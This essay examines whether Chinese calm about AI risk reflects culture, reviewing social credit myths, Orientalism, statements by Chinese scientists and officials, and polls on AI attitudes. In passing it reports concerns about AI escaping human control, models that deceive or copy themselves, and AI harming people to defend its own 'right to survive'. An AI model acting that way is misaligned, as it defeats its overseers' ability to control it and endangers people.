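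In *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, Horsley describes the social credit system as it was in 2018. Under a plan the central government published in 2014, agencies shared records of whether companies and individuals obeyed regulations, kept contracts and carried out court judgments. Serious offenders went on public blacklists, and several agencies could then restrict what they did. There was no national score. Adults who had never borrowed money, run a business, broken the law or defaulted on a judgment were unlikely to be in the database. In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report for the German think tank MERICS, Drinhausen and Brussee (2021) add that the original plan did not include an all-encompassing score.

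Much of the confusion came from Sesame Credit, a private scheme run by Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. It scored customers who opted in. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* says that an executive suggested beer buyers might count as less trustworthy than nappy buyers, and that 5% of a customer's score depended on their friends' scores. The company later denied that purchases affected scores, according to DigiChina's *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems*, and a low score brought no sanctions. In 2017 the central bank refused Sesame Credit a licence. Foreign commentators nevertheless often treated it as a forerunner of a government programme.

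Some cities did run scoring schemes. Suining reportedly took points away for petitioning the government and for online comments, and Rongcheng did so for littering or jaywalking. Brussee notes in *China's social credit score* that these schemes were controversial in China too, and official media criticised many of them. In 2019 the central authorities made clear that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens, and by 2021 Rongcheng's scheme was voluntary and could only give rewards. Translation added to the confusion. The Chinese term for credit reporting was often translated as "credit scoring", and the "social credit code" that every company had was only an identification number.

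Brussee writes in *China's digital paradox* that Western depictions of China's social credit system appear to have inspired the European Commission's proposal to ban social scoring by public authorities. Such a ban might be sensible anyway, but the version of that system usually cited as an example of social scoring was largely imaginary.

Foreign reports had some basis in fact. In late 2016 China's central government said it would explore a system of personal integrity scores, and the blacklists did harm people. Horsley mentions a student who wrongly lost a university place because his father had not repaid a loan. Brussee also thinks that talk of a fictional score distracted people from more invasive surveillance of those the Chinese state actually targets.

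He attributes the myth partly to a habit of treating China as the "negative opposite" of the West rather than as a real place, and partly to anxiety about digital technology in general. Greenfield adds in *Sincerity Systems* that Western accounts seldom included the views of Mandarin speakers, let alone those of people the system affected. Orientalism is therefore a plausible reason so many people believed the story, but bad translation and thin reporting might have misled them even without it.

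Corrections of the myth could also mislead. In *Correcting the record on China's 'social credit system'*, written for the state-run China Daily, Najmehchi (2019) called Western reporting "inaccurate at best and a total fabrication at worst". Much of that reporting was inaccurate, but the blacklists did exist.

Correcting the myth did not end cultural explanations either. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) suggested that a government system based on honesty and trust might be closer to Confucian ideas than outsiders presumed. It pointed out that *xinyong*, the word for credit, also means trust. Steinhardt and Göbel (2026), in *Protecting society from itself*, studied posts about the social credit system on Chinese social media and found that the state had some success in presenting deeper intrusion as protection for a society without norms. A citizen might approve of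 social credit because of a Confucian regard for trustworthiness or because officials have persuaded her that swindlers are everywhere, and the double meaning of *xinyong* doesn't show which.

### The reckless rival and the serene sage

Two opposite images of China bear on AI risk. In one, which General Moore's remark about moral compasses comes close to, Chinese developers are unfeeling or unscrupulous and will build anything. If this were true, American caution would achieve little, because China would build dangerous systems anyway.

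Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, objects to this use of China. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American defence contractor, told Wall Street analysts that the United States was at war with China. Povolny complains that the conversation had moved from responsible oversight to excuses for abandoning safeguards. She thinks the real motive for the race is profit. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that industry and national security figures use the race to resist regulation of large American technology companies. It also objects to accounts that portray China as a monolith and set it against a "democratic West".

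These criticisms concern how Americans use the image, and they would hold even if some Chinese companies were careless. Whether Chinese developers are more careless than American ones is a separate question, which depends on what they test and release.

The other image is of a China too old and wise to be afraid. Jan Krikke and Arnaud Bertrand both come close to this image when they contrast Western anxiety about machines with a Chinese tradition that never had cause for it. Writing in The Spectator, Mitchell describes a "new Orientalism" in which podcasters, bloggers and influencers contrast an enlightened East with a decadent West. She argues that they feel let down by their own societies and project their hopes onto another. Her description might fit some admirers of Chinese calm about AI, but she is explaining their motives rather than testing their claims.

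Both images make it hard to take seriously a Chinese scientist who worries about AI. People who see China as a reckless rival may dismiss her warnings as propaganda meant to slow America down, while those who see it as a serene sage may think she picked up her worries from the West.

Researchers and policy writers have applied the first image to debates about AI regulation. But McInerney, Mahoney and Povolny write about competition, surveillance and power, and none of them asks why people in China seem calm about an AI catastrophe. Critics who call the cultural explanation of that calm Orientalist are extending these writers' work, and should not cite them as having shown that the explanation is Orientalist.

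### Chinese authors of the image

Chinese people have also helped to create and spread these images. In *Chinese History and the Question of Orientalism* (1996), the historian Arif Dirlik argued that the idea of the Orient grew out of contact between Europeans and Asians and was not simply a European invention imposed on Asia. In his account, Asian intellectuals contributed to it and later used it to describe themselves.

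Dirlik was writing during a revival of interest in Confucius, when scholars and politicians credited Confucian values with East Asia's economic growth. Earlier in the century, many people had blamed the same values for China's failure to develop capitalism. He saw the appeal of the newer view, since a proud account of one's own civilization can help people resist Western domination. But he objected that it accepted the Western assumption that China has a single cultural essence, and that it helped those in power at home by hiding the differences among Chinese people.

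Official language today gives similar opportunities. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2017 that China's path offered "Chinese wisdom and a Chinese approach" to the problems facing mankind, and his "four confidences" include confidence in Chinese culture. An official who describes AI policy in these terms can present a decision by the current leadership as the outlook of Chinese civilization, so that anyone in China who objects to the decision appears to be objecting to the civilization.

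The charge of self-Orientalism is easy to overuse. Huawei calls its AI models Pangu, after the giant in Chinese myth who separated heaven and earth, but American companies also name products after Greek gods, and people don't treat those names as evidence of how the companies' engineers think. Mahoney's link between Confucian ritual and modern technology is a more serious candidate for the charge, but he is an American working in China, which shows how hard it is to sort such images by the writer's nationality. The charge is fairer when a scholar presents an idea from an old text as the permanent outlook of all Chinese people.

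Dirlik's analysis also affects what a quotation can prove. A Western reporter who hears a Chinese expert attribute calm about AI to the unity of heaven and humanity may take this as confirmation from inside the culture. The expert may be reporting what people around her think, but she may also be giving foreigners an explanation they already find familiar, or one that puts her country in a good light. The reporter cannot tell which from her words alone, and being Chinese does not mean she knows what 1.4 billion people privately believe.

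### Does resembling a trope make an explanation false?

A critic who rejects a cultural explanation only because it resembles an old Western image of the East commits the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. But the origin of a claim can affect how much weight we should give to people who repeat it. If many writers would call the Chinese serene whether or not it was true, their doing so is almost no evidence that it is. Their number doesn't help if they all took the idea from each other, as Said thought Orientalist scholars did. A reader who had relied on their agreement should return to whatever she would have thought without it, rather than conclude that the explanation is false.

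Horsley and Brussee refuted the belief in a national social credit score by examining the plans and regulations, and what cities and companies had actually done, rather than by pointing out that it resembled an Orientalist fantasy. The belief that the Chinese state watches its citizens closely is true, even though it fits the same fantasy equally well.

Many critics who prefer political explanations say that people in China are calm about AI because the state promotes it and censors bad news about it. This explanation resembles the image of the Oriental despot and his docile subjects, which is at least as old as that of the serene sage. If resemblance to a trope were enough to refute an explanation, it would refute this one too. A critic who accepts the political explanation because there is evidence for it has to let defenders of the cultural one offer evidence too.

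*Cyber-Leninism*, a chapter on how China governs the internet, warns against two mistakes. One is forcing China into a general theory, which may miss what is specific to it, such as the assumptions and fears of the people who staff its political system. The other is "cultural exclusivity", which in this debate would mean treating China as so different that nothing learned elsewhere applies to it. Critics of Orientalism are usually alert to the second mistake, but some make the first when they assume that a cultural explanation must be a stereotype and do not ask what Chinese engineers and officials have written about the dangers of AI.

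## The written record of Chinese scientists, philosophers and officials

In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, of an American defence think tank, told a congressional hearing that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes the remark and cites ten years of talks and papers by three senior scientists in response. Defenders of the cultural explanation need not go as far as Mahnken. Bing Song, for example, reports that many Chinese philosophers are worried about human autonomy. But the claim that Chinese thinkers are calm about an AI catastrophe can be checked against what many of them have written.

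### Scientists who expect trouble

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented people from building a "superbrain" that surpassed the human brain. He gave technical reasons, arguing that engineers could copy the workings of the brain and that machines could run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He hoped the superbrain would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but allowed that people might meet either "angels or devils".

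Huang ended that article with a line from the English mathematician Alan Turing about seeing only a short way ahead and yet seeing plenty that needs doing. He had translated it into Classical Chinese, and a foreign reader could easily mistake it for a Confucian maxim.

In 2021 Huang and six colleagues published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a person can. They worried about models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and what they called the uncontrollability of consciousness. In 2023 Huang signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asking developers to pause training of models larger than GPT-4 for six months. By 2025 he preferred to speed up work on defences, which he compared to building a stronger shield rather than blunting the spear.

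Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the most active centres of AI safety research in China. He thinks safety has fallen behind capability and wants the two to advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. This argument isn't obviously Chinese either. Zhou spent more than ten years at IBM in the United States, and he introduced his graph soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, published a similar one. Someone who thinks Chinese scientists got their concern about AI risk from abroad could fairly cite him.

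Zhang Bo, who helped to found the field in China in 1978, is more concerned with existing machines. In Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when they approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He meant that neural networks are unreliable, and he dismissed the idea that anyone would misuse AI to make weapons. He has also warned of catastrophe if machines develop "subjective consciousness", and he doubts that a machine can be both intelligent and completely obedient. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells protection for AI systems, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the danger.

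Other Chinese scientists talk about AI risk much as American doomers do. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, comparing AI to nuclear technology in 2023. He said that, given the choice, humanity might have done best never to discover uranium and radium. In 2024 he and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua dean, signed a statement that unsafe AI might threaten human existence "within our lifetimes". The Western computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio also signed it.

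Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI might cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against superintelligence, reports that he also signed the 2023 pause letter and an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It also reports that in April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe.

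Zeng has also said that a superintelligence may see people as people see ants. He asked why it should be kind to humans if humans cannot be kind to other kinds of life. He doesn't cite the classics here, but the thought is close to the non-anthropocentrism that Song finds in them. Song uses that idea to explain Chinese calm about AI risk, while Zeng seems to find it a reason for alarm.

### A philosopher and a sceptic

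Zhao Tingyang, Arnaud Bertrand's main example of a Chinese thinker on AI, published a book on the subject in 2022. Xuejian Zhou writes in a review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, that the "elegy" in the book's title is for humanity. Zhao thinks the danger would begin with a machine that could reflect on itself, because it could rewrite its program and the rules of society to suit its needs. He proposes that people build self-destruct mechanisms into any such machine. He does not fear present systems, which he regards as Turing machines (devices that follow rules step by step) without a point of view.

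Zhao's account of the danger depends on a theory of consciousness, and a philosopher from any country might offer it. His political remedy, however, draws on the old Chinese idea of *Tianxia*, "all under heaven", which he develops into a world system that belongs to no one country and serves the interests of all. He thinks that only such a system could restrain dangerous technology and the capital and power behind it. He therefore uses Chinese tradition to justify strict controls.

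Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, is much more doubtful about warnings of extinction. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) begins with Geoffrey Hinton, the British-Canadian AI pioneer, telling a Shanghai conference that AI might soon threaten human survival. Scientists and officials from many countries nodded, then went back to competing. Dong asks why, if the threat is truly existential, even survival can't unite humanity.

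Dong argues that countries and companies compete to define the risk. When Americans stress existential danger from frontier models, they make their own companies look indispensable for controlling it. Europeans stress ethics and trustworthiness because they are experienced regulators. Dong applies the same analysis to China, whose description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Dong's explanation is entirely political and does not mention Confucius.

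Dong does not deny that AI could kill everyone, and still wants technical research and contingency plans. The argument also has a gap, because a failure to cooperate on AI is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. Governments have also failed to cooperate fully on climate change, and Dong accepts that the evidence for climate change is solid.

Some scientists are more directly sceptical and think that machines will never match human intelligence. In a survey that Zeng and a colleague ran in 2021, about one in five of the most distinguished respondents doubted that they would. One objected that computer science still rests on mathematical logic and cannot capture the probabilistic character of human society. Another thought that current scientific methods could not uncover how human intelligence forms. Western scientists have made similar technical and philosophical objections.

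### Counting statements and counting people

Wasil and Durgin searched for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), then used the results to find further terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment" (making AI pursue the goals that people intend). They favoured statements by officials and senior academics who advise the government, and followed a similar procedure for the United States. In both countries they found experts who feared AGI, systems that escape human control, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Scientists at Peking University, for example, wrote that such an explosion would by default end in catastrophe. In 2020 Fang Binxing, a network security specialist, described AI systems that might harm people to defend their own "right to survive".

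The study refutes Mahnken's suspicion, but it doesn't show that experts in the two countries worry equally. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and such a search would probably find some in any two countries. They say that their search was not systematic and that they did not try to describe debates over how likely the dangers were. They call the Chinese scholars who fear for human existence an "influential minority" but did not count them.

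The 2021 survey at least shows what share of its respondents held each view. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 valid replies, collected online between May and July 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT. It defines strong AI as AI that matches or surpasses people in every aspect of intelligence. About 29% of the respondents worked in AI as scholars or developers, another 27% worked in other natural sciences, and only 5% worked in the humanities and social sciences. Sixty-three held fellowships or similar honours from Chinese scientific bodies.

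| Share who said that strong AI... | All respondents | Respondents with honours |
|---|---|---|
| poses a risk to human existence | 68% | 72% |
| should be developed | 77% | 79% |
| can coexist harmoniously with humans | 69% | 69% |

If nearly all respondents answered every question, at least 45% must have thought both that strong AI threatened human existence and that people should develop it, and at least 37% must have believed in both the threat and harmonious coexistence. The second group saw a danger despite believing in harmony, contrary to what some versions of the cultural explanation would lead one to expect.

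The survey does not show that two-thirds of Chinese AI researchers fear extinction. Anyone could answer it, and the team shared it on the messaging service WeChat, so people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Respondents who worked in AI were less likely than the others to see an existential risk. The question also set no level of probability, so someone who put the chance at one in ten thousand could truthfully have said yes. The danger did not seem close to respondents with honours, only about 5% of whom thought that autonomous AI could reach the human level by 2030.

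Song explained Chinese calm partly by saying that many philosophers there do not believe machines will surpass people. The survey gives her little support, since more than three-quarters of the AI professionals thought strong AI was achievable, and scholars in the humanities and social sciences did not differ significantly from them. But the survey included only about 55 of those scholars, and Zeng and Sun don't say how many were philosophers.

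For *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), Zeng's Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and a partner institute later asked academics, people in industry and members of the public about the pause letter's proposal. According to the Jamestown Foundation, 27.4% supported a pause. The two surveys used different samples, so their results can't be compared directly. Still, they suggest that many educated people in China see a danger in advanced AI and would continue building it.

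### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

MIRI dates China's willingness to discuss AI governance with other countries to the national AI plan of 2017. Official language has changed since then. For years, officials favoured the word "controllable". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS points out that the word can refer to cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as well as political control.

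The ethical norms of 2021 contained the first hint of a change, and officials made clearer statements in 2023. In July Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. In November China joined the United States and other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions the risk that people might lose control of the most advanced systems.

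In a 2024 technical standard, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, told companies offering generative AI to be cautious about models that can deceive people, or copy or modify themselves. It also told them to suspend any user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day.

That September, TC260 also issued the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework as a toolbox rather than binding law. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), by late 2025 the framework covered two catastrophic risks, AI being used to build weapons of mass destruction and AI escaping human control. The framework also called for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks.

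Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" in January 2026, at a Politburo study session on future technologies. On 17 July he applied the phrase to AI at a conference in Shanghai, saying in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026) that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this was his first known mention of the danger in connection with AI specifically.

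The sentence was a small part of the speech. Xi also called AI a "rare, historic opportunity" and promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. The summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits the sentence on loss of control but keeps another about keeping AI always under human control. Arcesati is not convinced that China's leaders mean the same thing as safety researchers. The day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay in which human control seemed to include preserving human judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real change of emphasis, because leaders used to mention safety last and briefly, but she leaves open whether action will follow.

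Within four days in September 2026, Chinese officials made statements that a selective reader could cite as proof of either alarm or indifference about AI. On Saturday the 12th, the minister of state security published his essay on the dangers of AI. The essay named six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). On Monday, the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering". On Tuesday, Guo said that safeguards were needed promptly to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

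The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that Guo made his remark about fearmongering after a journalist asked him about an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic. Amodei wanted a global slowdown, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and that Washington should keep restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. A Chinese spokesman would probably have objected to that essay whatever his government thought about rogue AI.

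The Chinese and US governments had agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to begin new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Officials held the first talks in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to the United States. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two sides would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round of talks in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

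Washington called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Guo called them an inter-governmental dialogue on AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* adds that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents, whereas Xinhua's short announcement named no particular risk. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control.

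### How much weight the quotations can bear

People who want cooperation with China have collected many of these quotations, and they have a reason to choose the most promising. MIRI claims in its memo that Zeng, Yao and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, have expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. But it quotes Xue only as complaining that international agreements on AI are fragmented and not effective enough. It also quotes Xi's sentence on loss of control but none of his enthusiasm.

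Some of these speakers may have adapted their words to foreign listeners. Zeng was addressing the Security Council, Xi's audience included foreign leaders, and Dong's article appeared in China Daily, an English-language state newspaper. This explanation fits Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo much less well. Logogram takes their views mostly from Chinese-language sources. Many of these are speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody had promoted abroad, so they are unlikely to have been propaganda for foreigners.

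Pressure at home is harder to discount. The same author thinks that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines and that prominent ones sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but that they have more freedom before the leadership settles its view. If that is right, statements made before then are better evidence of what experts believe. Huang had little to gain from official approval when he wrote about devils in 2015, whereas an expert who warns of "loss of control" after July 2026 is repeating the president. Silence is also hard to interpret, because an expert who says nothing may be unworried about AI or cautious about speaking.

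If they are sincere, the quotations from these dozen experts show that people can grow up with the Chinese tradition, write in its idiom and still fear that AI will destroy humanity. They cannot show how common that fear is, so a defender of the weak version of the cultural explanation can answer that these experts are exceptions.

The defender can also point out that few people in China work on the problem. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, whose cause gained legitimacy after some of them appeared at foreign summits and signed international statements. Even then, safety came second to economic growth. Logogram notes that Huang's own academy has not produced much safety research. One reader of the essay found the thinking in it "narrow and shallow", and counted only eight areas of AI safety research in which Chinese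 institutions produced more than a tenth of the papers. That count is at best a rough indication, because it comes from a quick look at an online map of science.

A small research community doesn't necessarily mean that few people are worried, because its size also depends on funding and career prospects. A better measure would be a survey asking a random sample of Chinese AI researchers how likely they think a catastrophe is, rather than whether AI poses a risk at all.

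## Opinion polls and what they can show about culture

A poll can show how common a fear is if the pollster asks about that fear and reaches people who resemble the population. The best-known polls of Chinese attitudes to AI mostly asked whether people like, trust and use AI products, so they are poor evidence about fear of a catastrophe. They are better evidence about general enthusiasm, and researchers can use them to test roughly whether that enthusiasm correlates with a Confucian heritage.

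### The main polls

Since 2022 the polling company Ipsos has run a yearly survey called the AI Monitor. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, takes many of its international figures from this survey. Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they agreed with eleven statements, such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Others were about whether these products made them excited or nervous, whether AI would soon change their daily lives, and whether companies using AI would protect their personal data. None of the statements was about extinction or loss of human control.

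The Chinese figures in the AI Index need some care. Ipsos gave Stanford the 2025 data for China, which may not appear in Ipsos's published reports, according to a footnote. The chapter's chart of how far people trust their governments to regulate AI covers 30 countries but omits China. According to the text, agreement with the statement about benefits rose nine points in China between 2022 and 2025. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Zilan Qian cites the index as showing agreement above 85% in China and below 45% in the United States.

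The newer figures show a similar gap. Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of respondents in China were excited about AI. The American figure was 33%, according to the Slovenian news site 24ur, relaying a CNN report. The public relations firm Edelman found a larger gap in trust, with 87% of Chinese respondents and 32% of Americans saying they trusted AI.

Five researchers at the University of Melbourne produced the study that newspapers call the KPMG survey, which KPMG partly funded. The study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), reports the views of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

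A separate summary of the Chinese results from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) reports both widespread acceptance of AI and widespread concern about it. In China, 68% of respondents were willing to trust AI and 92% accepted or approved of it. But 67% were concerned about negative outcomes, and 51% had experienced or seen them. Only 10% thought that the risks outweighed the benefits. If the same people answered both questions, at least 57% were concerned about AI but did not think its risks outweighed its benefits, which makes them hard to classify as either optimists or doomers.

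Secondary accounts of this study contain mistakes. Qian, for example, attributes it to the University of Queensland. The New York Times reports that 69% of people in China saw more benefits than risks, while the Chinese summary gives 69% as the share who thought current safeguards were sufficient. Both figures may be correct, but writers should check the Times's figure before quoting it.

Pew Research Center, which has some of the best samples of any polling organisation, left China out of the surveys it ran between January and April 2025. It interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States, by telephone or face to face in nearly every country surveyed. The samples were nationally representative and included Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and Mexico, so they can help compare China's neighbours with one another but not with China.

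The 2021 survey by Zeng and Sun is still the closest thing to a Chinese poll on extinction from AI. In it, 68% of respondents saw a risk to human existence, but they were self-selected and cannot be treated as representative of the public. The large polls have better samples, but they asked about AI products rather than extinction.

### What a favourable answer can mean

Qian thinks the polls are ambiguous even about ordinary enthusiasm. A person who agrees that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may be excited about it, or she may think that it is important and inevitable and that she must not miss out on it. Qian compares this with learning English, which many Chinese people called beneficial because it stood for modernity and the future, even if they seldom used it. A question about trust is just as unclear. Someone who says she trusts AI may mean that she trusts the technology, trusts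 its answers, or trusts it to bring opportunities.

A respondent may also think AI will be good for the country but bad for her. Qian quotes an economist who compared the 1998 reforms of China's state enterprises to major surgery, without which the patient would have died. Millions of workers lost their jobs in those reforms, and Qian believes the experience taught people that the only way to survive an upheaval is to join it quickly. If people see AI as painful but necessary in the same way, they might tell a pollster its benefits outweigh its drawbacks while expecting to suffer from it themselves.

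Qian supports this reading with examples of people's behaviour. In 2023 more than 250,000 people in China paid for basic courses in AI. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies so that engineers could install OpenClaw, an AI agent, for them, despite repeated government warnings about its security. Fear might well explain this behaviour, but so might excitement. Qian points out that Americans also buy AI courses and try every new product, and that observers in the United States simply call it hype.

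Qian's complaint that most survey questions are too binary is only partly fair to Ipsos, which asks about excitement and nervousness separately. People can report both, and many do. In India in 2026, for example, 79% of respondents said they were excited and 63% said they were nervous. By contrast, Stanford HAI put China and Indonesia at the top for excitement in 2025, with nervousness below 50% in both countries. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the enthusiasm in China is mostly disguised dread, because a woman who worries that younger colleagues will overtake her might not say that AI products make her nervous.

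Gillespie and colleagues asked directly about the fear of falling behind. Across all the countries in their study, half of employees felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI at work. Polls can therefore measure the fear that Qian describes, and it is common well beyond China. Asking the Chinese public the same question, along with one about excitement, could show how often people feel both.

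Song and Krikke offer cultural reasons why Chinese people do not dread AI. If Qian is right, some of the people who gave favourable answers may dread it, which would leave the cultural explanation with less to explain. But Qian's argument shows only that the polls are compatible with widespread fear, not how many people are afraid. Qian also accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, particularly among those who benefited from the reforms.

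### Who answers, and how freely

The Melbourne study used an online survey. Stanford HAI warns that such surveys can over-represent younger, more urban and more educated people in emerging economies, as happened in Nigeria. Such people probably use AI more than farmers or pensioners do and may like it better. The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they took age and education into account. This weakens the objection but does not fully answer it, because villagers who join an online panel may differ from their neighbours in other ways.

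Estimates of how many people in China use AI suggest that poll results depend heavily on who is asked. The bank Morgan Stanley reported that 80% of its Chinese respondents used AI at least once a week, and in the Melbourne study more than 80% of Chinese employees used it regularly at work. But in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, Wei (2026) describes a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people in which only a little over 54% used AI at all. The surveys had different dates, questions and populations, so they may not conflict. Still, if the measured share of users can vary by 25 points or more, the measured share of enthusiasts might too.

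At least one question in the Melbourne study also seems to lack measurement equivalence. In China, 58% of respondents were concerned about AI-generated content or bots manipulating elections. China has no competitive national elections, so these respondents may have been thinking about foreign elections, local congress elections, or elections in general. An American with the same concern was probably thinking about the next vote in her own country, so comparing the Chinese and American percentages would mean comparing answers to different questions.

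Researchers can sometimes correct for differences in how people use a survey's answer scale. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), the political scientist Gary King and three colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. King's team also had respondents rate several fictional people on the same scale, including one who could not vote and felt that nobody in government cared. When the team used these ratings to adjust the answers, Mexicans came out as having more say than Chinese respondents. A study of AI could do something similar by describing, say, a woman who uses a chatbot every day but thinks that machines might one day take control, and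 asking people in each country how worried she is.

Polls may also be distorted by preference falsification, since the Chinese state promotes AI and respondents may hesitate to tell a stranger that they dislike it. Political scientists estimate such concealment with a list experiment. They give one random group a short list of harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts shows what share of people agree with the sensitive statement, without requiring any individual to admit it. The researchers then compare that share with the share who agree among people asked directly.

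Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg's *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019) used list experiments in an online survey in China. On four standard questions about regime support, direct questioning gave figures 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher than the lists did. List experiments are imprecise, and people might misunderstand the task, but the four results were very similar.

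Subtracting 25 points from a poll about AI gives only a rough check on how much concealment could matter, because saying that you dislike chatbots is surely less dangerous than saying that you oppose the Communist Party. If 26.5 points of the excitement that Ipsos measured in China were false, 56.5% of respondents would still be excited, compared with 33% in the United States. Respondents in China also seem to have felt free to complain in the Melbourne study, where 62% reported inaccurate results from AI. Concealment may exaggerate the gap between the countries, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

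### A test across countries

If Confucian heritage is the main reason for Chinese enthusiasm about AI, as the strong version of the cultural explanation implies, then people in Japan, South Korea and Singapore should be enthusiastic too, and more so than people in countries without that heritage. A rival hypothesis is that people welcome AI where living standards have risen quickly within their lifetimes. It predicts high enthusiasm in emerging economies, whatever their philosophical or religious traditions, and lower enthusiasm in countries that have been rich for longer.

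The table compares Ipsos's 2026 results for emerging and advanced economies, as conventionally defined. This division is a rough stand-in for recent growth, and a poor one for Thailand, which has grown slowly for some years.

| Country | Confucian heritage | Type of economy | Excited about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Emerging | 83% |
| India | No | Emerging | 79% |
| Thailand | No | Emerging | 77% |
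| Indonesia | No | Emerging | 76% |
| South Korea | Yes | Advanced | 74% |
| Malaysia | No, but a large Chinese minority | Emerging | 71% |
| Singapore | Yes | Advanced | 61% |
| New Zealand | No | Advanced | 40% |
| Australia | No | Advanced | 36% |

Among the seven Asian countries, the three with a Confucian heritage rank first, fifth and seventh. Their average rank is 4.3, compared with the 4 expected if heritage made no difference. Japan further weakens the heritage hypothesis because it had some of the lowest levels of agreement of any country in Ipsos's 2025 results, as Stanford HAI notes. Singapore and Malaysia are a useful comparison because they are neighbours with a shared colonial past. About three-quarters of Singapore's citizens are of Chinese descent, compared with less than a quarter of Malaysia's. Yet Singaporeans were less excited than Malaysians (61% to 71%) and slightly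 more nervous (58% to 53%).

The economic hypothesis fits better, but not perfectly. The five emerging economies average 77% and the four advanced ones 53%, but South Koreans were about as excited as Indonesians despite living in a rich country. South Korea's result could support the heritage hypothesis, as could the fact that both it and Singapore were far above Australia and New Zealand. But Indonesia, Thailand and India were even further above Australia and New Zealand, so Confucian heritage is unlikely to explain the gap.

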